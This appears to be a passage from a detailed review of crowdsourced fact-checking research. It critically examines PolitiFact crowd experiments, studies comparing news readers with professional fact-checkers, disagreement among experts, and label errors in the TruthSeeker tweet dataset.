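Before the task, workers answered questions about themselves and took a short cognitive reflection test, made up of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if three farmers plant three trees in three hours, nine farmers need three hours to plant nine trees, but many people say nine hours. Roitero and colleagues then gave each worker a "discernment" score, which was higher for workers whose ratings separated the truest statements from the falsest more than other workers' ratings did.

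| Characteristic | Relation to discernment |
|---|---|
| Reflection test score | correlation of 0.154 |
| Age | correlation of 0.125 |
| Education, income | no significant correlation |
| Political views | liberals 0.245, conservatives −0.208 |
| Party | no significant difference |
| View of a wall on the US-Mexico border | opponents 0.173, supporters −0.377 |

These effects are small. The reflection test accounts for about 2% of the variation in discernment (r = 0.154). The gap between liberals and conservatives is about a third of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen liberal would score higher than a randomly chosen conservative about 59% of the time. The confidence interval for that gap runs from 0.028 to 0.879, so the true difference could be close to zero.

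The pattern also changed when Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) ran a similar task with claims about COVID-19 in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* Workers who called themselves conservative matched PolitiFact's exact grade 21% of the time, liberals 16%, and the very conservative 13%. Random guessing would give about 17%. Scores on the reflection test made no significant difference, and weighting workers by those scores or by their political views did not noticeably improve the combined ratings. Requesters would therefore probably gain little by selecting or weighting raters by background.

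### Rating statements as truer than they are

Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, gave the same 180 statements to 200 new workers, who rated seven other qualities, such as precision, neutrality and the speaker's trustworthiness, as well as overall truthfulness. Draws, La Barbera and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, searched these ratings for signs of bias and formed seven hypotheses, which they registered publicly and then tested on new ratings of the same statements.

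For this they converted all ratings and expert verdicts to −1, 0 or 1 and subtracted the verdict from each rating. The average error was 0.33, so workers overrated truthfulness by about a third of a step. It was 0.32 in the older ratings.

The average error of 0.33 is less informative about gullibility than it seems. Each worker received equal numbers of statements from each grade, so the expert verdicts average zero and a worker's average error equals their average rating. Workers answered on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and someone who chose "agree" every time without reading would have an average error of 1. The 0.33 could therefore come from people who believed false statements, people who tend to agree with any statement they are shown, or a minority who answered without reading.

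Draws and colleagues also found that workers overrated statements more when they liked the speaker, with a correlation of 0.25. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, but the same worker rated both liking and truthfulness on five-point scales, so people who tend to pick high numbers would produce some correlation even if neither rating influenced the other.

More confident workers made larger errors (a correlation of 0.20). Workers with a stronger belief in science also seemed to do worse, the opposite of what Draws and colleagues expected, but this relationship is less trustworthy because it appeared only when they controlled for other traits. They found no evidence that workers favoured statements from their own party, or that scores on the reflection test were related to errors. The last result is consistent with the earlier correlation of 0.154, because a study with a few hundred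 workers and a strict significance threshold could easily miss an effect that small.

Draws and colleagues suggest hiding the speaker's name where possible. This would stop workers from giving higher ratings to politicians they like, but some statements, such as "I voted against the bill", cannot be checked without knowing who made them. Some aggregation methods instead try to correct for such biases after the ratings are collected.

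### Is it 57% or 84%?

Published figures for how often crowds get the two-way label right vary widely. In *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024) list 0.571, 0.580 and 0.627 for the three experiments described so far on the 180 statements. They compare these with 0.826, from work by Allen and colleagues on news articles, and 0.841, from a PolitiFact experiment that La Barbera led in 2020.

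The paper is inconsistent about the low figures. Its text gives 0.571 for Roitero and colleagues, 0.580 for Soprano and colleagues and 0.627 for Draws and colleagues, but its results table gives 0.571 for Soprano and colleagues and 0.580 for Draws and colleagues. In either case the crowd did little better than guessing. Someone who tossed a coin to rate 120 PolitiFact statements, half of them true, would be right between 41% and 59% of the time in about nineteen out of twenty attempts.

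The 0.841 accuracy figure largely measures how well people copy a verdict. Workers in that experiment could search the whole web, and Roitero and colleagues report that around 73% of them used PolitiFact's own site. The figure therefore can't be compared with results from workers who had no access to the site.

The overrating that Draws and colleagues found probably explains part of the low scores. To calculate accuracy, La Barbera and colleagues averaged each statement's ten ratings and counted it as "true" if the average was above the middle of the scale. If every false statement averaged 0.3 on a scale from −2 to 2 and every true one averaged 0.7, the ratings would separate them perfectly, but all would count as true. With equal numbers of each, accuracy would be 50%. Moving the dividing line from 0 to 0.5 would raise it to 100%.

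Real ratings are much messier than this, but there are signs that the workers knew more than the 57% figure suggests. When experts graded two statements differently, individual workers in the 2021 and 2022 experiments ranked them in the same order as the experts 62% to 66% of the time, depending on how one treats ties. A researcher with a few dozen expert labels could use them to choose a better dividing line.

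### Changing everything at once

La Barbera and colleagues suspected that the earlier tasks had been too long and confusing and that the Mechanical Turk workers had done poor work, so they redesigned the task and recruited 200 Americans from Prolific, a platform with a better reputation for data quality. Ten workers again rated each of 120 PolitiFact statements.

| Measure | Soprano and colleagues | Draws and colleagues | La Barbera and colleagues |
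|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way accuracy | 0.571 | 0.580 | 0.817 |
| Alpha between crowd averages and experts | 0.204 | 0.065 | 0.681 |
| Alpha among workers | 0.089 | 0.040 | 0.219 |
| Mean squared error (grades 0 to 5) | 2.497 | 2.691 | 1.484 |

Someone who gave the middle value, 2.5, to every statement would have a mean squared error of 2.92 on a set with equal numbers of each grade. The two older crowds did only slightly better than that, while the new one had roughly half that error. Alpha among the new workers was still low at 0.219, but by the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of ten workers' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.74.

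This is strong evidence that a paid crowd can do much better than the earlier experiments suggested. It is no help in finding out why, because nearly everything changed:

- The platform was Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk.
- The statements were from 2022 instead of 2007 to 2015, and none were Australian.
- Workers rated eight statements instead of eleven (including two test statements in each case), and no longer took the reflection test.
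- They used PolitiFact's six grades instead of a five-point agreement scale.
- The interface led them through reading, searching and rating in separate steps, where the old one had shown everything together.
- They earned about $3.60 instead of $2.

Any of these could be responsible. The new statements may have been easier to check, in which case the old workers would have done well on them too. The change of scale may have reduced the tendency to agree. Better pay and a shorter task may have kept careful people from leaving. In the new experiment, 73% of those who started the task completed it, compared with 11% in Draws and colleagues' experiment.

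Separating the explanations would require changing one thing at a time or running all the combinations. Giving the old task and the old statements to Prolific workers would show the platform's effect, and giving the new task to Mechanical Turk workers would show how much of the improvement remains without Prolific. La Barbera and colleagues say they did not set out to do this. They suspect that worker quality mattered most, but they call this speculation and say that further experiments are needed.

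The mean's advantage over other ways of combining ratings was also smaller with this crowd. The mean's results varied less from statement to statement, but the errors of the mean, median and mode did not differ significantly. That makes sense if the mean helps mainly by recovering information from widely scattered ratings.

La Barbera and colleagues conclude that a crowd needs political diversity, but their data don't support this very well. Democrats reached an accuracy of 0.758, independents 0.761 and Republicans 0.654, all lower than the whole crowd's 0.817. However, each group supplied only some of the ten ratings per statement (about two, for Republicans), and a smaller panel is usually less accurate whatever its politics. A fair test would compare ten Democrats with a mixed group of ten.

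They also found that workers who agreed more with other workers agreed more with the experts (a correlation of 0.785), and suggest using agreement between workers as a sign of quality when no expert labels are available. In the COVID-19 study, Roitero and colleagues advise against relying on it. Both may be right about their own data, because workers who disagree with the crowd tend to be wrong when most of it is right, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy when the crowd is close to guessing or shares an error.

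### The same claims, four months in a row

La Barbera and colleagues chose recent statements partly because they read the COVID-19 study as showing that ratings get worse as a statement ages. According to that study's abstract, the "time-span has a major effect" on quality, but the analysis later in the paper points to a different cause.

For that study, Roitero and colleagues selected 60 claims about the pandemic, dating from February to early April 2020, that PolitiFact had graded. In May, 100 Mechanical Turk workers rated them, ten for each claim. The researchers repeated the task with 100 new workers in each of the next three months. Agreement with the experts was clearly lower in July and August than in May and June, even though the later workers had had more time to hear which claims were false.

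The workers also had to supply a link and write an explanation of at least fifteen words, which the researchers used to look for the reason. They examined answers to 24 claims that workers had repeatedly misjudged, and classed an answer as noise if its link was unrelated to the claim and its text explained nothing. One such link led to a site for making flashcards. Noise made up about 15% of these answers in May, 20% in June, 51% in July and 75% in August. The average time spent on a claim fell from 222 seconds to 140.

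So the crowd had changed, and the age of the claims was probably not the cause. Within every batch, errors were larger for the claims from April than for the older ones from February, the opposite of what we would expect if age increased errors. The August workers had passed the same kind of test as everyone else, with one obviously true and one obviously false statement. The 42% chance of passing by luck suggests that such a test does not keep out people who click at random, particularly if they can retry after failing.

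Individual ratings of the same claim correlated at only 0.33 between May and June, while averages of ten ratings correlated at 0.87. By August, the averages had also diverged from those of earlier months. Averaging can compensate for a moderate amount of random clicking, but not when most raters click at random.

Some workers accepted the researchers' invitation to do a second round. They spent longer on each claim than newcomers in the same month and were mostly at least as accurate. Roitero and colleagues conclude that people learn from experience, but workers willing to repeat a dull task may instead have been more conscientious from the start. Comparing the first-round work of those who returned with that of those who didn't would help show which explanation is right.

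The study's other errors are more interesting than the noise because careful workers made them. Some workers rated a "pants on fire" claim as true, apparently because the politician had said it. Others checked only part of a claim, or found information about Mardi Gras in 2021 when the claim was about 2020. For 13 of the 24 claims, workers judged by one part of the claim or by how plausible it sounded. In most of these cases, they had found a fact-checking article with the right verdict but rated the claim differently.

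The special search engine hid PolitiFact but not Snopes or FactCheck.org, two other fact-checking sites that often examine the same claims. In May, 12% of the links that workers chose came from Snopes and 7% from FactCheck.org. Some of the crowd's success therefore comes from reading other experts, which is a sensible way to check a claim but isn't possible for a rumour that no expert has looked at yet.

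The 2025 revision of Soprano's thesis, which brings together much of this work, concludes that non-experts' judgments often align with those of experts, and that quality depends on timing and on the workers' experience, with "improvement over time". For the COVID-19 claims, returning workers did improve, but newcomers got worse. The thesis also concludes that rating several qualities of a statement helps to predict whether it is true. However, La Barbera and colleagues, including Soprano, write that combining the seven qualities had not improved predictions of the experts' verdicts by much.

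### Workers who ask a chatbot

The experiments of 2020 to 2022 predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Today, a worker who wants to save time can paste the statement into a chatbot and copy the answer. None of the experiments above measured how many workers do this, but we can work out how it would affect a vote.

In the earlier example, eleven independent raters who were each right 60% of the time reached 75% accuracy by majority vote. If five of them instead copy the same chatbot, which labels about 80% of the statements correctly, the majority is right about 81% of the time, so the copying improves the labels. When the chatbot is right, the majority needs only one correct vote from the other six raters and almost always gets it. When the chatbot is wrong, all six must be right, which happens about 5% of the time.

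Copying a chatbot becomes a problem when the researcher adds raters. If 46 of 101 raters copy the chatbot, the majority is right only 80% of the time, compared with 98% for independent raters, because the majority's answer nearly always matches the chatbot's. Even workers who use different chatbots may not be independent, since the models could have learned the same false claim from similar text.

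Agreement coefficients would not reveal the problem. In the example with eleven raters, chance-corrected agreement would rise from 0.04 to about 0.26 if half of the statements were true, and a researcher would probably conclude that the workers had become more careful.

The usual safeguards, which exposed workers who clicked at random in the COVID-19 study, would not help much either. A chatbot can rate an obviously true statement above an obviously false one, and it can supply a relevant link and fifteen words of explanation.

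A chatbot can also make the special search engine ineffective. If PolitiFact's verdict is in the chatbot's training data or turns up in its web search, a worker who copies its answer is passing on the expert label. The crowd would then match the experts very well, for much the same reason as in the 2020 experiment where most workers used PolitiFact's site. Researchers could prevent this by collecting ratings before any fact-checker has published a verdict, then comparing the ratings with the verdict once it is published. Workers might still all copy the same wrong answer, but the comparison would reveal it.

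## News readers compared with professional fact-checkers

Two studies published in 2021 tested whether groups of ordinary Americans could match a professional fact-checker in judging news articles, and they reached opposite conclusions. Each team hired its own fact-checkers and had several judge every article, so the studies also measured how often experts disagree. The PolitiFact experiments could not measure this because they had only one published verdict per statement.

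### Judging from the headline

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* that small crowds do about as well as fact-checkers. Facebook gave them 796 articles that its software had selected because they were popular, covered civic or health topics, or seemed likely to be false. They removed dead links and articles whose headline and opening sentence made no factual claim, then randomly chose 207 of the rest.

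Three fact-checkers hired through Upwork read and researched all 207 articles. The crowd of 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers rated 20 articles each, spending an average of 36 seconds per article. Half of the workers saw only the headline and opening sentence, and the other half also saw the publisher's web domain. Everyone labelled each article "true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure" and answered seven questions on seven-point scales, for example about whether the event had happened and whether the article was unbiased. The average of the seven answers served as the article's rating.

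The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. All three chose the same label for 49% of the articles, two agreed on another 42%, and all three chose different labels for the remaining 9%.

Allen and colleagues then simulated crowds of various sizes, each half Democrats and half Republicans, and correlated the crowd's mean rating with the mean of the three fact-checkers. The correlation was 0.58 for eight workers who had seen the publisher and 0.57 for twelve who hadn't, neither significantly below 0.62. For 22 workers who had seen the publisher, it was 0.66, significantly above 0.62.

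The crowd also predicted the fact-checkers' most common label fairly well. Given one article that the fact-checkers called true and one that they didn't, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time if the workers had seen the publisher and 83% if they had not, compared with 50% for guessing.

To classify individual articles as true or false, the researchers chose the cut-off on the rating scale that worked best for 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. The crowd was right 82.6% of the time when the set contained only articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74.2% when it contained only disputed ones. The actual mix was about half and half, which gives an overall accuracy of roughly 78%. The 0.826 that La Barbera and colleagues compared with their own crowd's accuracy therefore appears to describe only the easier half of the articles.

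Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but the agreement of 26 Democrats with the fact-checkers was not statistically significantly higher than that of 13 Democrats and 13 Republicans. An all-Democratic crowd did need only about half as many people as a balanced one to match the level at which fact-checkers agree with one another. A platform that wants to avoid accusations of partisanship can therefore balance its crowd with little loss of agreement, if it can pay for more ratings.

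Allen and colleagues could not audit how Facebook chose the articles and acknowledge that the company might have supplied easy ones. However, their method worked even better on headlines that researchers had picked for an earlier study, so Facebook's articles were at least harder than those.

### Judging new stories

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, asked people to judge stories that were still spreading. Each day, a preregistered algorithm picked the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of three groups of websites known for publishing false stories. One group leaned left, one leaned right, and one had no clear leaning.

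*Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre that ran the study, reports that a panel of six fact-checkers and a sample of 90 Americans judged each article. Both groups could read the full text and submitted all ratings within 72 hours of publication. The study collected 12,883 ratings from the public on 135 articles.

The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as correct and simulated crowds of up to 25 people by drawing from the public's ratings. As a benchmark, they calculated how often one fact-checker agreed with the others' most common answer. Sanderson and Tucker (2021), who co-authored the study, report its results in *A Modest Ox*.

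| How the crowd's answers were combined | Crowd's accuracy | One fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules such as the most common answer, random or politically balanced crowd | below 63% | 72.8% |
| Simple rules, people with high political knowledge | 64% | 72.8% |
| Best machine-learning methods | 68% | 69.4% |

The machine-learning methods used articles with expert labels to learn how to combine the crowd's answers. Most did no better than the simple rules. Two reached 68%, one with 25 ordinary people and the other with ten who knew a lot about politics.

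Godel and colleagues conclude that no approach matched professional fact-checkers. That conclusion is reasonable for the simple rules, which fell about ten percentage points short. It is weak for the best machine-learning methods, which fell short by 1.4 points, or fewer than two of the 135 articles.

### Why the conclusions differ

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) tried to reconcile the two studies by having new workers rate the articles from both. Four journalists also rated them. The workers rated how misleading each article was. Some only opened the article, others also had to search for evidence, and the rest looked at links that the searchers had found. Each article received 54 ratings in each of these three conditions, divided equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

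Part of the difference between the original studies comes from an uneven benchmark. Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the mean of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with just one other. The mean of three is easier to predict because some of their errors cancel out. If the fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.62 and their ratings are equally spread out, a crowd that correlates at 0.66 with their mean correlates on average at only about 0.57 with each of them. Resnick and colleagues noticed the same problem and found in the original appendix that, in a like-for-like comparison, the crowd did slightly worse than a fact-checker. Allen and colleagues' data therefore partly support Godel and colleagues' conclusion.

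Godel and colleagues' benchmark was also slightly uneven, because they compared the crowd with the whole panel but each fact-checker with only the other members. A smaller panel gives a less stable answer, which probably lowered the fact-checkers' score. But the researchers counted a two-to-two tie as "not misinformation", which may have raised it.

Sanderson and Tucker think the choice of articles could explain much of the difference. All of their articles came from low-quality sites, while Facebook's also included mainstream news, which they say people judge more accurately. Resnick and colleagues' results suggest this isn't the full explanation. On 98 of the articles from low-quality sites, 19 or more workers predicted a journalist's rating better than three other journalists did. The workers agreed less with the journalists on these articles than on the rest, but the journalists also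 agreed less with one another.

These workers had advantages over Godel and colleagues' respondents. They had passed a test on the instructions and answered at least two of four political knowledge questions correctly, and they rated the articles weeks or months after publication. Sanderson and Tucker also suspect that timing matters, because corrections may not exist yet when a story is new.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested the timing explanation more directly in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They selected articles with the same kind of daily algorithm but also included mainstream sites. One group rated false or misleading articles within 48 hours of publication, and another rated the same articles three to five months later. Participants in both groups rated an article, searched online, and then rated it again.

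Searching made people more likely to call a false article true, by 7.1 percentage points when the article was new and 6.6 points months later. Aslett and colleagues report relative increases of 22% and 18%, which implies that about 32% of people believed the new articles before searching and about 37% believed the old ones. People were therefore no better at recognising false stories after several months. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the researchers weren't testing crowds, but this is still evidence against timing as the main explanation.

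Searching increased belief in false articles here, but it brought Resnick and colleagues' workers closer to the journalists. This difference may be partly because searching can also increase belief in true articles. In another of Aslett and colleagues' experiments, it raised belief in true stories from low-quality sites by 10.5 points and belief in false stories by 5.7. A crowd that changed in this way would believe more false stories but would also be better at telling true stories from false ones. Resnick and colleagues' searchers were also a more select group, since only 28% of the people assigned to that condition passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% in the condition without research.

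The method of combining ratings may matter more than the articles or the timing, although none of these studies isolates its effect. Godel and colleagues' simple rules used answers such as "true" or "false or misleading" and typically took the most common one. Allen and colleagues averaged detailed ratings and used expert labels to choose the cut-off. For the PolitiFact statements, the mean also did better than the most common answer, and a badly placed cut-off could hide much of what the workers knew. Godel and colleagues' best machine-learning methods, which also learned from expert labels, came much closer to the benchmark than their simple rules did.

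Allen and colleagues reported accuracy separately for articles on which fact-checkers were unanimous and articles on which they disagreed, whereas Godel and colleagues' headline figures combine the two. If three of five fact-checkers call an article true, the "correct" answer would reverse if one of those three changed their mind, so a crowd can be marked wrong without having made a mistake.

Leaving out disputed articles would avoid this, but it can change a study's findings. Aslett and colleagues repeated their analysis using only false articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. The effect of searching kept its direction, but in two of four experiments it was no longer statistically significant. A platform also can't leave out disputed articles, since it doesn't know which ones are disputed until several experts have checked them.

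### How often fact-checkers agree

Professionals disagree a good deal when they judge the same material separately. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38 among Allen and colleagues' three fact-checkers and 0.42 among the fact-checkers in Aslett and colleagues' experiments, who came from leading national media organisations. In *NewsBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models report news, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 for experts verifying claims. These figures may be similar partly by coincidence, since the tasks and the number of labels differed, but all are far below the 0.67 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions.

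Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason fact-checkers disagree. Allen and colleagues had their fact-checkers discuss some of their disagreements after a trial round and found reasoned differences of opinion rather than misunderstandings. In *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study with fact-checkers, several struggled to explain how they get from the evidence to a verdict, and one referred to "instinct". The same person complained that short labels make reality "much simpler than it is". Some organisations, such as the British charity Full Fact, instead publish a verdict of one or more sentences, which a dataset builder then has to turn into a label.

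Expert labels can also be wrong. The *NewsBench* team asked senior fact-checkers to review more than 200 claims that an AI model had marked as false and other experts had marked as true. In 60% of these cases, the model was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. One text stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in force. The review covered only these disagreements, so the 60% is not the experts' overall error rate.

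Verdicts published by organisations, which usually pass through several editors, seem to be more consistent. *FACTors* (2025), a paper on a large collection of fact-checks, describes a comparison of 22,349 articles by Snopes and PolitiFact. Both had checked the same claim in 749 cases, and their ratings differed in 228. (*FACTors* reports this as 6.5%, but 228 of 749 is 30%.) Only one real conflict remained after the researchers allowed for differences in rating scales, in the exact claim and in the date of the check. Datasets that combine ratings from both sites may be less consistent, because a program that copies the ratings does not allow for these differences.

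Raw agreement between organisations can also be misleadingly high, because they mostly check claims that turn out to be false. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of verification requests and verdicts, reports that only 8% of nearly 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". At PolitiFact, 11% of ratings were "true" or "mostly true", and at Snopes 29% were. If both sites assigned verdicts at random in these proportions, they would still agree 66% of the time on whether a claim was at least "mostly true".

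Other comparisons have found less agreement among fact-checkers. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers*, found only moderate agreement between *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact on Donald Trump's statements. Lelo compared five Brazilian fact-checking groups during the 2022 presidential debates and found widespread inconsistency on claims that more than one group had checked. The groups used conflicting methods and interpreted the candidates' words differently.

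Even deciding whether two fact-checking organisations agree takes judgment. For *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, two of the researchers independently looked up 100 PolitiFact claims on other sites and recorded whether each site had checked the claim and reached the same conclusion. The two researchers' records matched for 94% of the claims when they searched Snopes, but only 82% when they searched FactCheck.org.

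### What a perfect crowd would score

If the expert labels contain errors, a crowd that is always right will sometimes be marked wrong. For example, if every claim is either true or false and each of three experts is independently right 80% of the time, the experts' majority label is right for 89.6% of claims. A perfect crowd would disagree with that label on the other 10.4% and score about 90%.

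A fourth expert, also right 80% of the time, would agree with the majority in about 74% of cases. A crowd that scores 74% therefore does as well as an individual expert on this test, but it isn't necessarily as accurate. The table shows how the score can mislead.

| | Actually right | Matches the majority of three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd that is always right | 100% | 90% |
| Another expert, making independent errors | 80% | 74% |
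| Crowd that shares all the majority's errors and makes some of its own | 75% | 85% |

The last crowd is less accurate than the expert but scores eleven points higher. The crowd and the experts might, for example, have trusted the same mistaken news report, and their agreement about that story would raise the crowd's score.

Disagreement among experts limits correlations in a similar way. If each expert's rating is the experts' average view plus an independent error, and two experts correlate at 0.62, then a crowd that always gave the average view would correlate with one expert at √0.62, or about 0.79, and with the mean of three at about 0.91. Allen and colleagues' benchmark of 0.62 is therefore well below the maximum, and their crowd's correlation of 0.66 with the mean of three experts left a lot of room for improvement.

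Resnick and colleagues' crowd came closer to the maximum possible correlation with a single journalist. The journalists' ratings correlated with one another at 0.65, which puts that maximum at about 0.81. The average rating of 18 workers who had searched for evidence reached 0.74, slightly more than the 0.73 for the average of three other journalists.

A crowd can also do better against the benchmark merely because the experts agree less with each other. In Allen and colleagues' study, the fact-checkers' ratings correlated at only 0.56 on political articles, compared with 0.69 on the others. Allen and colleagues write that the crowd did "particularly well" on political news relative to this benchmark, but the crowd's agreement with the fact-checkers was about the same on both kinds of article.

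Higher agreement among crowd workers does not necessarily mean more accurate labels. In a study by Resnick and colleagues, workers agreed with one another most when they examined the same few links (intraclass correlation 0.51, compared with 0.46 when they searched for themselves). But large groups of workers who did their own searches matched the journalists better. The researchers suggest that the shared links led workers to make the same mistakes.

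To explain such results, Resnick and colleagues describe a rating as the sum of the truth, an error shared by the whole group, and the individual rater's noise. Averaging the group's ratings doesn't remove the shared error. Journalists can share an error too, so hiring thirty of them would produce a very stable label but wouldn't show that the label was correct.

The data show that ratings differed systematically between political groups. Among workers who searched for evidence, the averages of two random groups of 18 correlated at 0.94, but the averages of 18 liberals and 18 conservatives correlated at 0.88. Liberals also agreed more with the journalists. About two liberals could predict a journalist's rating as well as another journalist could, while it took five or six conservatives to do the same.

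The liberal workers may have been better at judging the articles, or they and the journalists may have shared a political bias. The ratings fit both explanations equally well.

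## TruthSeeker: crowd labels joined to fact-checkers' verdicts

Crowd workers may judge news through their politics, but they can help label it without deciding what is true. In *The Largest Social Media Ground-Truth Dataset for Real/Fake Content*, Dadkhah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took statements that PolitiFact had checked and asked workers only whether tweets agreed with the statements. Their dataset, TruthSeeker, has more than 180,000 labelled tweets from 2009 to 2022, far more than fact-checkers could have examined one by one.

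### From agreement to truth

Dadkhah and colleagues started with 700 true and 700 false statements. They first tried extracting keywords automatically, but this brought in irrelevant tweets or too few, according to Mor's *AI-Powered Fact Verification*, which rebuilt part of the project. The team therefore chose two to five keywords per statement by hand and searched Twitter for them, which produced about 186,000 tweets, an average of 133 per statement.

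Workers on Mechanical Turk then compared each tweet with its statement. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Truth Seeker Dataset 2023*, the project's official page, lists five possible answers: agree, mostly agree, mostly disagree, disagree and unrelated. Three workers judged each tweet, and their majority answer became its agreement label. Combining that label with PolitiFact's verdict gives the tweet's truth value:

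| Agreement label | Statement is true | Statement is false |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | True | False |
| Mostly agree | Mostly true | Mostly false |
| Mostly disagree | Mostly false | Mostly true |
| Disagree | False | True |
| Unrelated, or no majority | Unknown | Unknown |

This improves on copying one label to every tweet about an event, which developers have to do with CREDBANK. If a rumour is false, a tweet that repeats it is labelled "false" and a tweet that debunks it is labelled "true". However, the files also store the statement's own verdict beside each tweet, in a column called "target". A developer who trains on that column by mistake will mark the debunking tweet as false.

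The conversion also has a logical gap, because a tweet can contradict a false statement and still be false. Suppose a politician says that a town has 500 homeless people when it has 2,000. Someone replies, "Nonsense, it's more like 50." The reply disagrees with a false statement, so it counts as true. (There is no such problem with true statements, since anything that contradicts them must be false.)

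### How good are the agreement labels?

Mor reports that all the workers had "Master" status, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record across many tasks. That should exclude most workers who answer at random, but it doesn't show that a worker can tell sarcasm from agreement.

The 456 workers each made more than 1,200 judgments on average, compared with about eighteen in CREDBANK, so one person who misunderstands the question can affect many tweets. Mor points out that "agreement" is ambiguous, since workers might confuse the tweet author's opinion with their own. If a tweet repeats a false statement and a worker answers "disagree" because they don't believe it, that vote counts towards calling the tweet true. The other two workers can outvote this mistake, unless one of them makes it too.

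With three raters and five possible answers, a tweet can easily end up without a majority, as when the votes are "agree", "mostly agree" and "disagree". The dataset also has a three-answer version that merges "mostly agree" with "agree", which gives those same votes a majority for "agree". Mor removed the tweets with no majority and the unrelated ones, which left about 150,000. The two groups together therefore seem to make up about a fifth of the tweets. Removing them is sensible, but it also takes many of the hardest cases out of the test data, so a detector will score higher than it would on everything the search found.

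*POLygraph* (2024), a Polish dataset, gives some idea of how hard the task is. Its annotators judged whether a tweet's author believed a news story, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.43 even though they could read the story and the entire discussion around the tweet. Independent raters who were each right 83% of the time would have about the same kappa on a simpler task with two equally common answers, and a majority of three would be wrong about 8% of the time. TruthSeeker's task is different, but an error rate of around 10% for its agreement labels would not be surprising.

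### How the errors combine

Suppose the agreement label is wrong for 10% of tweets and PolitiFact's verdict for 5%, independently. Out of 1,000 tweets, 95 have a wrong agreement label and a correct verdict, and 45 have a correct agreement label and a wrong verdict. These 140 tweets all receive the wrong truth value. Another five have both errors, which cancel out. For example, if PolitiFact wrongly rated a statement false and the workers wrongly decided that a tweet disagreed with it, the tweet correctly becomes "true". The overall error rate is 14%:

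0.10 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14

The 5% is probably too high for plain mistakes by PolitiFact, given how rarely its verdicts really conflict with those of Snopes. But a correct verdict on a statement can still be wrong for a tweet that repeats it. "Unemployment has fallen for six months" may have been true when a politician said it in 2014. Someone who tweeted the same words in the spring of 2020 was wrong, but the tweet would count as true because it agrees with a true statement. One of the dataset's files has a timestamp for each tweet, so a developer could remove tweets from the wrong period, but they would have to look up the statement's date, which isn't among the listed fields.

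Wrong verdicts also produce more concentrated errors than wrong agreement labels. If 5% of the 1,400 verdicts were wrong, 70 statements and about 9,300 tweets would be affected. About 120 of the 133 tweets per statement would get the wrong truth value, and the other 13 would be right by accident. Those 120 tweets share a topic and several words, so a detector can learn the mistake as if it were a fact. Scattered errors are harder to learn because they have less in common.

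This clustering also makes test results less certain, because the effective sample size for verdict errors is roughly the number of statements, not the number of tweets. A test set with all the tweets from 140 statements would have about 18,600 tweets. At a 5% error rate, seven of the statements would have a wrong verdict on average, but by chance there could easily be three or eleven, so the share of tweets with a wrong verdict could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. If the same errors fell on tweets independently, the share would almost certainly be within half a percentage point of 5%.

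### Half-truths, jokes and stray keywords

Some tweets get a wrong label even when neither the workers nor PolitiFact makes a mistake. For example, a politician might say, "The governor closed ten hospitals and raised the beer tax," and PolitiFact might rate this false because no hospital closed, even though the beer tax did go up. A tweet that complains only about the beer tax agrees with half of the statement, so a worker might reasonably choose "mostly agree". The conversion then labels the tweet "mostly false", although everything in it is true. In the version with three answers, the label is "false".

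A true statement can lead to the opposite error. If a tweet repeats the statement accurately but adds an invented explanation, workers may well choose "agree", and the dataset then labels the invention as true. The 14% above doesn't include such cases, because both the agreement label and the verdict are correct. The error comes from using agreement with a whole statement to judge everything in the tweet.

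Jokes are difficult for a different reason. Suppose the false statement is that a mayor has banned cats, and someone tweets, "Finally! Mine has already hired a lawyer." One worker may read this as agreement, another as mockery and so as disagreement, and a third may choose "unrelated" because the author isn't making a serious claim. The tweet counts as false if two workers take it literally and as true if two see mockery, though neither label makes much sense for a joke.

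Other datasets deal more directly with jokes and ambiguous tweets. Thibault, Tian and colleagues (2025) note in their survey of 75 datasets, *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, that AntiVax, a collection of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, doesn't count humour or sarcasm as misinformation. *POLygraph* has a "no-claim" answer for tweets whose author's view is impossible to determine. TruthSeeker's closest equivalent is "unrelated", which fits poorly when the tweet is a joke about the statement itself.

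The "unrelated" answer, which CREDBANK's raters did not have, works better for tweets that only share keywords with a statement. A search for "Michigan", "hospital" and "vaccine" might return a tweet by a nurse in Detroit describing a first day at work. If the workers choose "unrelated", the tweet correctly gets no truth value. But a worker who is skimming may see three matching words and click "agree", and if two workers do this, the nurse's tweet will be labeled true or false based on an unrelated statement.

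### What common words give away

Thibault and colleagues tested whether a program could predict TruthSeeker's labels from common words alone. They removed words such as "the" and "and", took the 40 most frequent words that remained, and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The program reached a macro F1 of 66.8%, where guessing in proportion to the labels gives 50.0%. (Macro F1 averages the scores for the two labels, and each score counts both missed items and false alarms. With two equally common labels it is often close to accuracy.)

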